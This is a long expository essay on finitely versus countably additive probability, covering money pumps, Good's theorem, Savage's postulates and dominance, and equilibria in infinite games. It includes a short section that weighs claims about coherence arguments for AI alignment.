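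The failure in Dubins's example is the more serious of the two. Every number in that example has positive probability, so both accounts give the same conditional probabilities and neither can remove the conflict. For a countably additive agent, the conflict arises only when it conditions on null events, where the correct conditional probabilities are in dispute. The agent may also never receive such evidence, since recording the exact position of a point on a globe takes infinitely many digits. There are only countably many finite records, so countable additivity is enough to keep an agent's overall beliefs in line with its conditional ones if it learns only from such records.

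De Finetti's followers can also argue that if the length of a record has a limit fixed in advance, there are only finitely many possible records, and finite additivity is enough. Suppose the screen that displays N can show at most a thousand digits and shows "too large" for any longer number. Dubins's agent becomes certain of tails if it sees a number and almost certain of heads if it sees "too large". It gives "too large" a probability of just over 1/2, so its conditional beliefs agree with its overall belief. The paradox requires a screen that can display numbers of any length.

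## Paying to avoid information and losing money over time

In Dubins's example, an agent gives tails a probability of 1/2 but knows it will be certain of tails once it learns the winning number N. This conflict causes practical problems when the agent has to act both before and after it sees the number.

### A sure loss in two trades

Before the draw, a trader offers the agent a ticket that pays 1 if the coin lands heads. The agent thinks the ticket is worth 0.50 and buys it for 0.49. A screen then shows N. Whatever the number is, the agent is now certain of tails and thinks the ticket is worthless, so it sells the ticket back to the trader for 0.01. The agent has lost 0.48 whichever way the coin landed. The trader needs no information that the agent lacks and doesn't have to look at the screen.

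This loss takes only two trades, so de Finetti's followers can't dismiss it as they could the infinite Dutch books, on the grounds that infinitely many fair bets need not add up to a fair package. Infinity still plays a part, because the loss is certain only if the agent would sell after every possible number. Before the draw, a plan to sell only if N is 7 looks slightly profitable to the agent, since heads and 7 together have probability 0. The same is true of every other number. Yet the agent thinks that selling whatever N is would lose it 0.49, because it would give up a ticket worth 0.50 for 0.01. It would reject that plan if asked beforehand, but its agreement isn't needed, because it will carry out the plan anyway by acting on its beliefs once it has seen the number.

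For this kind of reason, *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) calls conglomerability a minimal requirement for stable sequential conditioning in prediction. It gives the example of a rule, proposed by the statistician Bruce Hill, that can fail this requirement. After n measurements, Hill's rule makes the next one equally likely to fall in any of the n + 1 intervals into which the earlier ones divide the number line. So after one measurement, the second is as likely to be higher as lower, however high the first was.

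Countably additive agents can fall into the same trap if they learn the exact position of a point. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine a dart thrown at a square board, with a narrow vertical strip covering 1% of it. The strip contains as many vertical lines as there are points outside it, so each line can be paired with a different one of those points. An agent that learns only which pair the dart hit will normally think the line far more likely than the point. Whichever pair it learns about, its confidence that the dart hit the strip rises from 1% to near certainty, and a bookmaker can exploit the change with two bets. But no finite record could contain this evidence, whereas a finite record can always contain the value of N, so a merely finitely additive agent can fall into the trap under much more ordinary conditions.

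### Good's theorem

Suppose someone offers the agent a gamble that wins 1 on heads and loses 0.9 on tails. Before the agent sees N, the gamble has an expected value of 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05, so it would accept. After seeing any number, it would expect to lose 0.9, so it would refuse and get 0. It would therefore pay up to 0.05 to keep the screen covered until it has decided.

This contradicts a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967, which says that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that will use it to maximise expected utility. Suppose the agent can learn which of the events E₁, …, Eₖ is true before it chooses an act. Let U(a) be the expected utility of act a now, U(a | Eᵢ) its expected utility given Eᵢ, and Mᵢ the expected utility of the best available act given Eᵢ. Then for every act a,

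U(a) = P(E₁)U(a | E₁) + … + P(Eₖ)U(a | Eₖ) ≤ P(E₁)M₁ + … + P(Eₖ)Mₖ.

The right-hand side is the value of looking first and then choosing. Looking is strictly better if, for some Eᵢ with positive probability, the act the agent would choose now is not among the best given Eᵢ. The theorem assumes that the agent will conditionalise on what it sees, that looking costs nothing, and that looking does not affect the acts or their outcomes.

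The equality is the law of total probability applied to payoffs. Countable additivity extends it to infinitely many possible observations when payoffs are bounded, but the equality fails in Dubins's example. The gamble is worth −0.9 given each number, and the probabilities of the numbers add up to only 1/2, so the weighted sum is −0.45, while the gamble's expected value is 0.05. The sum omits the 0.5 that heads contributes to the expected value.

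Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld's 1996 paper "Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion" examines when a Bayesian can design an experiment that is certain to raise the probability of a chosen hypothesis. This is impossible if the law of total probability holds, because the probability after the experiment must on average equal the probability before it. An agent that gives a hypothesis probability p then has at most a p/q chance of ending up with a probability of q or more. If it starts at 1/10, for example, its chance of reaching 1/2 is at most 1/5. For a countably additive agent that records its data in finite form, this limit holds even if the experimenter keeps collecting data and stops as soon as the results look good. The limit does not apply to Dubins's agent. The paper also describes a decision version of the problem, in which a Bayesian might rationally pay not to see the result of a free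 experiment.

"Is Ignorance Bliss?" (2008), by the same three authors, considers other agents that might pay to avoid information, including some that have a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose such an agent knows that a coin is fair, but has no idea how likely rain is and allows every probability from 0 to 1. Someone offers to say whether exactly one of "heads" and "rain" is true. Either answer would make the probability of heads as vague as that of rain. If the agent judges bets by their worst expected value, it would take a favourable bet on heads now but refuse it after hearing the answer. So such an agent can have a reason to avoid information even when there are only finitely many possibilities. Under Good's conditions, an agent with a single probability can have such a reason only if there are infinitely many things it might learn.

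### Foreseeing the second trade

The agent in the two-trade example can avoid the loss by looking ahead if declining the first trade also prevents the second. If it expects to sell the ticket for 0.01, it should not buy it for 0.49. But the trader can make the second offer independent of the first. After the agent sees N, the trader can offer it 0.01 for a promise to pay 1 if the coin landed heads. An agent that is certain of tails will accept, whether or not it holds a ticket.

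| Trades made | Result if heads | Result if tails | Expected value before seeing N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | +0.51 | −0.49 | +0.01 |
| Second only | −0.99 | +0.01 | −0.49 |
| Both | −0.48 | −0.48 | −0.48 |

An agent with perfect foresight knows it will make the second trade, so it can choose only between the last two rows. It buys the ticket as insurance against its later choice and loses 0.48 for certain. Arntzenius and colleagues' example has the same structure. Their agent foresees that it will accept both bets and that together they guarantee a loss, but it cannot prevent this.

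Foresight does help if the agent can avoid seeing N. It will then refuse the second offer, so it should be willing to pay up to 0.49 to have the screen covered. But a trader can charge it for this. Suppose the second offer is the only one available. An agent that pays 0.40 to avoid seeing N and then refuses the offer has lost 0.40 without making a bet.

### Can an agent learn any number?

Another reply is that the agent could not learn N exactly, so it could never be in this position. If the screen shows numbers only up to k, and "too large" for anything higher, looking becomes valuable again. The agent refuses the gamble if it sees a number and accepts if it sees "too large". Looking first is worth 0.5 − 0.45/2ᵏ, compared with 0.05 for accepting without looking.

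| Largest number the screen can show | Value of looking first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.275 |
| 5 | 0.486 |
| 10 | 0.4996 |
| No limit | 0 |

Quiggin (2004), in *Paradoxes and infinity*, proposes that a decision problem is badly posed if a result that holds for every finite n is strictly reversed in the infinite case, since we are finite creatures in a finite universe. Here, looking is better than not looking under every finite limit, but worse when there is no limit. The physicist Edwin Jaynes also dismissed such cases, complaining in a passage quoted in *Trust in Bayes* that nonconglomerability had become "a minor industry" among writers who took it for a real phenomenon.

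This reply is awkward for de Finetti's followers. If finite agents cannot face an unlimited range of observations, they don't seem to need beliefs about an unlimited range of tickets either. Arntzenius and colleagues also object to excluding infinite cases from decision theory just because they cause trouble, and would exclude them only as a last resort. And a model of an ideal agent often sets no limit on its memory, even though everything the agent records is finite.

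The time it takes to learn N may matter more than whether the agent can learn it. Suppose the screen shows one digit per second. For any period one can name, the agent is certain that if the coin lands heads, the number will take longer than that to appear. The trader can pay out on the ticket only after the agent has seen N and had the chance to sell. An agent that discounts payoffs by a fixed percentage per year therefore values the ticket at 0 from the start and won't pay 0.49 for it. The two-trade loss threatens only agents patient enough to care about payoffs with no limit on the delay.

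### Binding oneself to a plan

Arntzenius and colleagues treat this loss as they treat Eve's. If the agent can bind itself before the number appears, it should commit to refusing the second trade. If it can't, it is unlucky but not irrational.

In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) argues that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and suggests rejecting it. The defence does seem to excuse too much. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each of three swaps and end up with what it started with. It could also avoid the loss by binding itself, but most decision theorists would still say that something is wrong with its preferences. Arntzenius and colleagues could reply that circular preferences are irrational for other reasons, but they would then need to show that no comparable reason exists to reject beliefs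 that the agent expects to abandon whatever it learns.

Binding protects the agent, whether or not it excuses the beliefs. If the agent judges whole plans by its present beliefs, it will never choose one that loses at least some fixed amount in every state, because such a plan has a negative expected value and refusing every trade has a value of 0. Free information can't hurt it, since it can commit itself to ignoring what it sees. It can do even better by committing itself to accept the gamble only when N is above k, which gives it the same value as an agent whose screen has a limit of k. With k = 10, looking is worth 0.4996, and the agent would pay almost 0.45 to see the number, while an agent that cannot bind itself would pay up to 0.05 to avoid seeing it.

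For a designer who can fix an agent's policy in advance, binding is therefore the best of the three replies. Foresight alone leads the agent to buy insurance against its own later choices or pay to avoid information, and the designer may not be able to limit what the agent can learn. One drawback of binding is that, as with de Finetti's plan for betting on the coin, there is no best k, and the limiting plan, "always refuse", is worth nothing. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* studies this pattern, in which ever better choices converge to a much worse one, and observes that it can expose agents to a money pump even if their preferences have no obvious defect. Here the designer can at least choose a k that brings the plan's value close enough to the upper limit of 0.5.

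The designer also has to choose the plan as a whole, because deciding separately for each number leads back to "always refuse". Even by the agent's initial beliefs, accepting the gamble when N = n lowers the plan's value by 0.9/2ⁿ⁺¹, so refusing is better at each number. Eve likewise ends up taking the whole apple when she decides piece by piece.

The agent must then follow the plan against its own conditional beliefs. If k is 10 and the screen shows 11, the agent must accept a gamble that it is now certain it will lose. It will revise its policy if it still can. An agent bound to the plan can keep conditionalising, as Howson thought a Bayesian must, but its updated beliefs no longer guide its actions.

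If several copies of an agent act separately, they all need to be bound by a single policy. Suppose two copies turn over different tickets in Lévy's two-ticket lottery, and each can bet that the other ticket is higher, winning 1 if it is and losing 2 if it isn't. Each copy is certain of winning, so both accept. But at most one can be right, so together they lose at least 1. Arntzenius and colleagues describe a similar trap with a dartboard, in which two people who share their winnings see different information about the same throw. Both would gain from a binding agreement made beforehand.

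The designer could instead give the agent countably additive beliefs that are almost fair. Suppose ticket n has probability 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ⁻¹ after heads, so each ticket is 0.1% less likely than the one before. An agent that conditionalises with these beliefs refuses the gamble if N is 9 or less and accepts it otherwise. It does what a bound agent with k = 9 would do, but it never has to act against its beliefs or pay to avoid learning N. The 0.1% is as arbitrary as k, and de Finetti would object that the agent has no reason to favour the early tickets. A bound agent can keep its belief that the lottery is fair, but it needs a suitable plan for every decision it may face after seeing the number, including decisions its designer did not foresee.

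## Savage's theorem and strictly better acts

So far, an agent has been free to accept or reject the belief that an infinite lottery is fair. Savage's theory of rational choice limits this freedom, because it derives probabilities from preferences, and if there are only countably many states, these probabilities are never countably additive. The agent can then be indifferent between two acts even though one has a better outcome in every state.

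### Probability and utility from preferences

Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, use an example of Savage's. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth, which may be rotten. Adding the sixth egg to the bowl gives a six-egg omelet if it is good and no omelet if it is rotten, while throwing it away gives a five-egg omelet either way. Savage's agent ranks every function from states (here, "good" and "rotten") to outcomes, including impossible acts such as the one that gives a six-egg omelet even if the sixth egg is rotten. *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) defends ranking all these functions, arguing that an ideally rational agent should be able to compare any two hypothetical decisions, however few it actually faces.

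Savage imposes seven postulates on the ranking:

| Postulate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive. |
| P2 | If two acts agree outside an event, the preference between them depends only on what they do inside it. |
| P3 | The agent ranks outcomes the same way given any event that is not null. |
| P4 | Which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prize. |
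| P5 | The agent is not indifferent between all acts. |
| P6 | If the agent prefers f to g, then for any outcome x it can divide the states into finitely many events so that changing f or g to x on any one of them leaves the preference as it was. |
| P7 | If f is at least as good as every outcome that g could give, f is at least as good as g. The same holds with "at least as bad", and given any event. |

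Savage meant these as rules for choosing well. *On rereading Savage* (2021) mentions that, to comply with them, he corrected his first reaction to a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais.

The agent counts event A as more likely than event B if it would rather win a prize on A than on B. To turn this ranking into numbers, Savage uses P6 to divide the states into n events that are almost equally likely, in the sense that any r of them together are no more likely than any r + 1. If n is 1000, and A is more likely than some 300 of these events together but less likely than some 301, then A's probability must be about 0.3. A larger n gives a more exact value. Only one finitely additive probability fits all the comparisons, and under it an event with probability p contains events of every probability between 0 and p.

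Savage then fixes two outcomes, one better than the other, and gives them utilities 1 and 0. An outcome x between them has utility 0.7 if the agent is indifferent between getting x for certain and an act that gives the better outcome on an event of probability 0.7 and the worse one otherwise. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had measured utility this way using lotteries with given probabilities. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020) describe Savage's theory as combining von Neumann and Morgenstern's ideas with de Finetti's. The first six postulates imply that the agent maximises expected utility when choosing among acts with finitely many outcomes, and P7 extends this to all acts.

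### Why utility has limits

The postulates also imply that utility is bounded. Peter Fishburn published a proof in 1970 and credited the main idea to Savage. Suppose there were outcomes of arbitrarily high utility. We can halve the set of states repeatedly to get exclusive events with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Let G be an act that gives an outcome with utility of at least 2ⁿ on the nth of these events. The first n events alone contribute at least n to its expected utility, so G is better than any outcome the agent could have for certain. Let G′ be the same as G except for a still better outcome on the first event. By P2 and P3, the agent prefers G′ to G. But G is better than every outcome that G′ could give, so by P7 it is at least as good as G′, which is a contradiction. A similar argument shows that utility is bounded below.

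Some readers take this as a reason to change the postulates. *Utility need not be bounded* modifies the axioms so that not every function from states to outcomes counts as an act. The St. Petersburg game, which pays 2ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ and so has infinite expected value, remains as a second-class act. A version in which every other payment is a loss is excluded because its gains and losses have no definite sum.

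Countable additivity makes it easier to allow unbounded utility. *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016) explains that countably additive probabilities give expected values to some unbounded payoffs, while merely finitely additive probabilities give expected values only to bounded payoffs.

### A tie between unequal acts

In 2026 Shuo Li and Jingni Yang proved that Savage's postulates conflict with dominance, and Li described the result in *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*. Their dominance condition requires the agent to prefer one act to another if the first is never worse and is strictly better throughout some non-null event. Outcomes are points in an interval, such as amounts of money up to some limit.

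With countably many states, Savage's probability makes every single state null, like the tickets in the fair lottery. Suppose state 7 had a positive probability. Under Savage's probability, every event contains another event with exactly half its probability. But the event "state 7" contains only itself and the empty set, and neither has half its probability, so state 7 must be null. The same argument applies to every other state.

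Now let act g give utility 1/n in state n, and let act f give utility 0 in every state. Like the lottery that pays 1/n, g has an expected utility of 0. The first 100 states together have probability 0, and g gives at most 1/101 in every other state, so its expected utility is at most 1/101. The same argument with the first N states gives a bound of 1/(N+1), which is as close to 0 as we like for large enough N. Savage's agent is therefore indifferent between f and g, although g is better in every state.

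If utility jumps at some amounts of money, not every pair of shrinking improvements will tie. But an increasing function has at most countably many jumps, so Li and Yang can start from an amount where utility doesn't jump and add smaller and smaller bonuses.

Savage's postulates allow a countable set of states. *Clarification of some mathematical misunderstandings about Savage's foundations of statistics, 1954* (Wakker 1993) gives the example of a rational number drawn from between 0 and 1, where the probability that it falls in any interval equals the interval's length. The fair lottery on the integers is another example if, for every positive integer m, the numbers with a given remainder when divided by m have probability 1/m.

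### Uncountably many states

The same construction works on a larger set of states if some event of positive probability is a union of countably many null events. Let g give utility 1/n on the nth null event, let f give 0 on all of these events, and let the two acts agree everywhere else. Li and Yang therefore have to show that such an event always exists, which they can do only by using set theory.

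Suppose instead that every union of countably many null events is null, and let κ be the smallest number of null events whose union is not null. A theorem in David Fremlin's treatise on measure theory implies that κ is a weakly inaccessible cardinal, which is a very large kind of infinity. It also implies that κ is either no greater than the number of points on a line or a measurable cardinal, which is a still larger kind. Li and Yang exclude both cases by assuming the axiom of constructibility, which says that every set can be built in stages, with each new set defined from earlier ones. Dana Scott proved in 1961 that this axiom rules out measurable cardinals. The axiom also implies the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinity lies between the number of integers and the number of points on a line. The number of points on a line is then the smallest uncountable infinity, which is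 not weakly inaccessible, so κ must be greater than it.

The continuum hypothesis is enough by itself, without the axiom of constructibility, which many set theorists think is too restrictive to be true. We can split the states into two events of probability 1/2, split each of these into two events of probability 1/4, and so on. Each state then belongs to an infinite chain of shrinking events, and the states that share a chain form a null event. There are at most as many chains as points on a line. If only countably many chains contain states, the set of all states is a countable union of null events, as required. Otherwise, the continuum hypothesis implies that the number of chains containing states is the smallest uncountable one. If countable unions of null events were always null, applying Ulam's table with each chain treated as one state would then lead to the same contradiction as before.

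Some assumption beyond the usual axioms of set theory seems necessary. Liu explains that a countably additive probability on all sets of real numbers, agreeing with length on intervals, could exist if the continuum hypothesis is false and there is a suitable weakly inaccessible cardinal. An agent with such beliefs would satisfy all of Savage's postulates and respect dominance. Wakker remarks that nobody could construct these probabilities, so "if they exist, we will never meet them". This hardly favours finite additivity, because Lauwers proved that nobody can construct a fair lottery on all sets of integers either.

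### Earlier versions of the result

Stinchcombe traces the example with 1/n to a footnote by Seidenfeld and Schervish in 1983, and a variant to Ernest Adams in 1962. He adds that the example works with any finitely additive probability without lumps, since such a probability must give every finite set probability 0. That covers every Savage agent with countably many states. Wakker (1993), in *Savage's Axioms Usually Imply Violation of Strict Stochastic Dominance*, also showed that the problem is widespread. (One act stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of outcome and more likely to reach some level.) Violations of strict stochastic dominance arise whenever utility takes every value in some interval and the agent's probability is, loosely speaking, "constructive".

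Li contrasts these specific constructions with the new theorem, which applies to every probability that Savage's postulates can produce on all sets of states. The contrast is fair in the uncountable case, although Li notes that the earlier papers also used the axiom of constructibility. For countable sets of states, the new theorem adds little to Stinchcombe's remark.

Stinchcombe thought the example involves "not very much dominance". For any positive amount, the agent is certain that g is better than f by less than that amount. On Stinchcombe's enlarged set of states, g is better only on a null event. But in the original model, the agent is also certain that g is better.

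Wakker points out that Savage's agent never strictly prefers an act that is worse in every state, and that strict dominance holds for acts with finitely many outcomes. For two such acts f and g, there is a smallest positive difference d between the utilities they give in the same state. If g is never worse than f and is better throughout an event of probability p, its expected utility is higher by at least d × p.

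### What produces the tie

*Savage Without Monotonicity*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, treats the problem as a limit on how far Savage's theory can separate beliefs about states from tastes for outcomes. It lists five conditions, each of which would block the construction on its own.

| Condition | Effect on the example |
|---|---|
| Countable additivity | Countably many null events cannot together have positive probability. |
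| An explicit dominance axiom | The agent must prefer g, so it has to violate one of Savage's postulates. |
| Fewer acts, such as only those with finitely many outcomes | The improvement has a smallest size. |
| Fewer outcomes, such as only whole cents up to a limit | The improvement again has a smallest size. |
| Fewer states, such as a finite number | There is no endless sequence of null events to use. |

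Gaifman and Liu had already recommended the third condition for other reasons. They think a theory of choice needs to cover only decisions between finitely many options with finitely many outcomes in total, so they assign expected utilities only to acts with finitely many outcomes. This repair probably gives up the least, because finitely many outcomes can approximate any bounded payoff as closely as one likes. But such an approximation loses the difference between f and g.

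Li suspects that the universal domain is mainly responsible for the result but could not separate its effect from that of the other postulates. P6 seems to matter at least as much. Suppose an agent gives state n probability 1/2ⁿ. These beliefs are countably additive, cover every set of states and give an expected utility to every act with bounded utility. Since every state has positive probability, the agent also respects dominance. It violates only P6, because state 1 has probability 1/2 and cannot be divided. So an agent with countably many states can maximise expected utility, rank every act and respect dominance, as long as its beliefs are not infinitely divisible.

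Savage needed divisibility to make preferences determine a unique probability. De Finetti had assumed that one can divide the states into any number of equally likely events. According to Liu, Savage thought this postulate might seem "flagrantly ad hoc" but would be acceptable if the agent was convinced that some coin was fair and could imagine tossing it any number of times. Many agents plausibly meet this condition, but it is harder to see why rationality would require it, since an agent can lack a fair coin without being irrational.

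We could also keep the lottery fair but let its probabilities be infinitesimal. The average of g's payoffs on the first n tickets is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)/n. These averages are all positive but shrink to 0, so in the ultrafilter construction their sequence represents a positive infinitesimal. The agent then prefers g to f by an infinitesimal amount. This also violates P6, because any finite division of the states has a cell with non-infinitesimal probability, and making g much worse on that cell reverses the preference.

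### Coherence arguments about AI

Li's interest in the theorem comes from AI alignment. A common argument holds that an agent that does not maximise expected utility will sometimes choose a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse for it than some alternative whatever happens, and that pressure to avoid such choices should therefore turn advanced AI systems into expected-utility maximisers. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in 2023 that theorems like Savage's are not about dominated choices. Li goes further, arguing that an agent that satisfies all of Savage's postulates on the universal domain must be indifferent between some acts and others that dominate them. Li also suggests that if researchers infer an AI system's values by fitting an expected-utility model to its behaviour, the model may not distinguish an act from an improvement on it. Li calls these implications speculative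 and does not conclude that maximising expected utility is wrong.

Manifund's *Three impossibility theorems for behavioral AI alignment*, a funding proposal for this research, makes much stronger claims. It states that the coherence argument for instrumental convergence (the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as power) is false, and that "the case for behavioral alignment collapses with it". The theorem does not support claims this strong. The agent never prefers the dominated act, so a designer could have it break ties in favour of the better one. Such an agent would violate Savage's postulates, but its behaviour would otherwise be the same. A supporter of the coherence argument can also give up P6 and accept beliefs with lumps, under which maximising expected utility and respecting dominance are compatible even on the universal domain. The theorem does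 rule out relying on all of Savage's postulates and dominance at the same time.

It is less clear whether anyone could exploit the agent. Li writes that the tie is not a money pump and involves no circular preferences, but says in a comment elsewhere that a simple Dutch book is available against Savage's agent. Wakker also writes that one can make book against the agent, because it will exchange an act for one that is certain to be worse. This requires the agent to accept a trade about which it is indifferent. A trader cannot make the trade strictly attractive and still leave the agent worse off in every state.

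Li is right that the tie itself is not a money pump, but an agent with the beliefs behind it can face one, losing money on trades that it thinks strictly favourable. With countably many states, Savage's probability is merely finitely additive and is defined on all sets of states, so it must fail conglomerability in some countable partition. An agent that conditionalises is then vulnerable to a pair of trades like the one that cost Dubins's agent 0.48. Stinchcombe considers money pumps more serious than the dominance problem because the agent can lose a definite positive amount.

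### Monotone continuity

In 1964 Cesáreo Villegas found a condition on comparisons of likelihood, called monotone continuity, that makes the resulting probability countably additive. As *A foundation for probabilistic beliefs with or without atoms* (Mackenzie 2019) states it, if events B₁ ⊇ B₂ ⊇ B₃ ⊇ … are each at least as likely as A, then the event that they all occur is also at least as likely as A. The fair lottery violates this condition. For every n, "the winning number is above n" is more likely than "the winning number is even", but no number is above every n, so these events cannot all occur.

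A probability without lumps that satisfies monotone continuity must be countably additive. Suppose the events Bₙ shrink to the empty set but all have probability at least 1/10. Since there are no lumps, some event A has probability 1/10, and every Bₙ is at least as likely as A. By monotone continuity, the empty set is then also at least as likely as A, which is impossible because A has positive probability. The same argument works for any positive number in place of 1/10, so the probabilities of the Bₙ must go to 0, which is equivalent to countable additivity. Liu states the condition in terms of bets and adds it to Savage's postulates as an eighth.

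The economist Kenneth Arrow used the condition in his own version of Savage's theory and called it a "harmless simplification almost inevitable in the formalization of any real-life problem" (quoted in Mackenzie). De Finetti would have disagreed that it was harmless, because it rules out the fair lottery.

Monotone continuity restores dominance, but so does the weaker condition that countable unions of null events are always null. Suppose this condition holds and g is better than f in every state. The event that g is better by more than 1/k in utility grows to include every state as k increases, so it has positive probability for some k, and g then has the higher expected utility. Howson's rule about countable lists of certainties is therefore enough for dominance. This gives the rule a practical defence in addition to his argument from logic.

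A variant of Dubins's example shows that the rule is weaker than countable additivity even for an agent that satisfies Savage's postulates. A fair coin is tossed. If it lands tails, a point is chosen uniformly between 0 and 1. If it lands heads, the fair lottery picks a number n, and the point is chosen uniformly between 1/2ⁿ and 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. Suppose the agent considers only events about the point's location that the standard theory of length can measure. Any event with probability 0 given tails also has probability 0 given heads, so countable unions of null events are null, and the agent respects dominance. But the probabilities of the intervals from 1/2 to 1, from 1/4 to 1/2, and so on add up to only 1/2. Anyone who wants full countable additivity therefore needs conglomerability or some other argument besides dominance.

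### Restricting the events

A probability that satisfies monotone continuity and has no lumps generally cannot be defined on all sets of states, so the usual solution is to define it only on a σ-algebra of events. Acts must then be measurable, which for money payoffs means that "the act pays more than x" is an event for every x. Wakker points out that Savage's results remain valid on any σ-algebra and suggests that Savage used all sets of states only to make his book easier to read.

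If there are only countably many states, however, restricting the events doesn't help. Any σ-algebra on a countable set divides the states into at most countably many cells, each of which is the smallest event containing any of its states. Under countable additivity, some cell must have positive probability, and it can't be split into smaller events in the σ-algebra. That cell is a lump, which P6 does not allow. The designer has to give up P6 or make the states uncountable by adding detail to them, such as an endless sequence of coin tosses.

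Liu argues that Savage had no conclusive reason to leave out countable additivity. Savage objected that a countably additive probability cannot be uniform on the integers. But he derived his probabilities without assuming that any uniform division exists, so Liu thinks he was not entitled to this objection. Savage also objected that length has no countably additive extension to all sets of real numbers, but Liu points out that this depends on which axioms of set theory one accepts. Robert Solovay showed in 1970 that, if a certain large cardinal is consistent with the usual axioms, there is a model of set theory with only a weak form of the Axiom of Choice in which every set of real numbers has a well-defined length. Solovay's result shows that Savage's argument is incomplete, but anyone who accepts both the full Axiom of Choice and the continuum hypothesis still has to choose between the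 universal domain and countable additivity.

Liu chooses countable additivity on the basis of conceptual realism, the principle that theorists should idealise an agent only in ways that they can themselves conceive. We understand what it would mean to draw every logical conclusion from what we know, even though we can't do it, but we don't have a comparable understanding of betting on a set to which no length can be assigned. Such sets lead to the Banach–Tarski paradox, in which one divides a ball into finitely many pieces and reassembles them into two balls of the original size. Liu also sees a double standard when de Finetti's followers grant agents unlimited powers of deduction but don't let them accept infinitely many bets.

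The restriction leaves the agent unable to rank some bets fully. If a bet pays a prize when a randomly chosen point falls in a non-measurable set, the agent can conclude only that the bet is at least as good as a bet on any event inside the set and no better than a bet on any event that contains it. For some sets, these limits on the probability of winning are 0 and 1. If the agent has to rank such bets, it violates P1 unless it extends its beliefs, and de Finetti thought it should be free to do so. Stinchcombe quotes de Finetti's complaint that mathematicians prefer a theory with a unique and elegant answer even when the right answer is "any value lying between these limits".

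Li wants to keep the universal domain because an artificial general intelligence should, by definition, be able to evaluate every act. But a machine can carry out only a small part of those acts. Suppose that a state is an endless stream of digits and that the machine must choose after reading finitely many of them. The event that the machine chooses a given option is then a countable union of cylinder events, so every countably additive belief about the stream gives it a probability. An agent with such beliefs therefore loses the ability to evaluate only acts whose outcomes depend on the stream in ways that no such choice could produce.

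## Games between agents with infinitely many options

Savage's agent faces states of the world that don't respond to it. In a game, each agent's outcome also depends on what the other agents choose. In matching pennies, for example, two players each choose heads or tails, and player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. A predictable player will lose, so it helps to choose at random. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's options. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could raise its expected payoff by changing only its own strategy. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads with probability 1/2. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has an equilibrium.

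A game with infinitely many options may have no equilibrium. In an example that Abraham Wald gave in 1945, two players each name a positive integer, and whoever names the larger number wins 1 from the other. If the numbers are equal, nobody wins anything. Suppose both players' mixed strategies are countably additive. Then the probability that player 2's number is below N approaches 1 as N grows, so player 1 can get an expected payoff as close to 1 as it likes by naming a large enough number. Player 2 can do the same against player 1's strategy. Since their payoffs always add up to 0, at least one player expects 0 or less and could expect close to 1 by switching. The game therefore has no equilibrium in these strategies, not even an approximate one, in which no player could gain more than some small amount by switching.

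### Whose draw to average first

The argument fails if player 2 draws its number from the infinite fair lottery, because the number is then above any given N with probability 1. If both players draw their numbers this way, neither can gain by switching to a particular number, since every particular number loses with probability 1.

But it is unclear what the players should expect if they don't switch. As in Lévy's two-ticket lottery, given either player's number, the other player's number is certain to be larger. Averaging over player 1's draw first therefore gives player 1 an expected payoff of 1, while averaging over player 2's draw first gives −1. Fubini's theorem guarantees that the two orders agree for countably additive strategies on the integers with bounded payoffs, but they can disagree when the strategies are only finitely additive.

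Flesch, Vermeulen and Zseleva (2017), in *Zero-sum games with charges*, explain that two finitely additive strategies do not always determine an expected payoff. If player 1 picks an even number with probability 1/2 and player 2 picks a multiple of 3 with probability 1/3, then both happen with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. But "player 1's number is larger" isn't a finite combination of events like this one, and many joint distributions are consistent with both strategies but give this event different probabilities. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *All Games Have Equilibria*, prove that player 1's expected payoff can be anything from −1 to 1.

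One could always average over the same player's draw first. According to Capraro (2011), in *Solution of Wald's game using loadings and allowed strategies*, David Heath and William Sudderth showed in 1972 that the game then has a value, but the player whose draw is averaged first has the advantage, even though the rules treat both players alike. Capraro restores the symmetry by representing the difference between the two players' numbers with a finitely additive probability on the integers that stays the same when every number shifts by a fixed amount. Such a probability can give the positive integers any share from 0 to 1. Capraro chooses one that treats n and −n alike, so the share is 1/2 and the game is worth 0 to both players. This is the natural answer, but it comes from requiring symmetry and not from the players' strategies.

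The players can't each choose their own order of averaging either. If each averages first over the opponent's draw, both expect to lose, and if each averages first over its own, both expect to win. Samuel Karlin's general existence theorem, published in 1950, is false because he overlooked this problem. Khan and colleagues give a counterexample in which the theorem's method leads both players to expect −1, although their payoffs always add up to 0.

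### An equilibrium for every bounded game

Khan and colleagues prove that every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium in finitely additive strategies. There can be any number of players, even infinitely many, and each can have any non-empty set of options. Payoffs don't have to be continuous, but they must all lie between −B and B for some number B, which excludes gambles like the St. Petersburg game. Earlier theorems needed much stronger assumptions. *Existence of equilibria in countable games* (2012) describes a 1997 theorem by Massimo Marinacci, which guarantees finitely additive equilibria under certain conditions on the payoffs. Khan and colleagues point out that these conditions essentially limit the theorem to games with continuous payoffs on compact sets of options, which already have countably additive equilibria.

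One way to handle the order of averaging is to make the joint probability part of the equilibrium. The joint probability must treat the players' choices as independent, so the probability that player 1's option is in set A and player 2's is in set B must be the product of the two separate probabilities. Every player's expected payoff is then a single average over the same joint probability, and no player may gain by switching to any single option.

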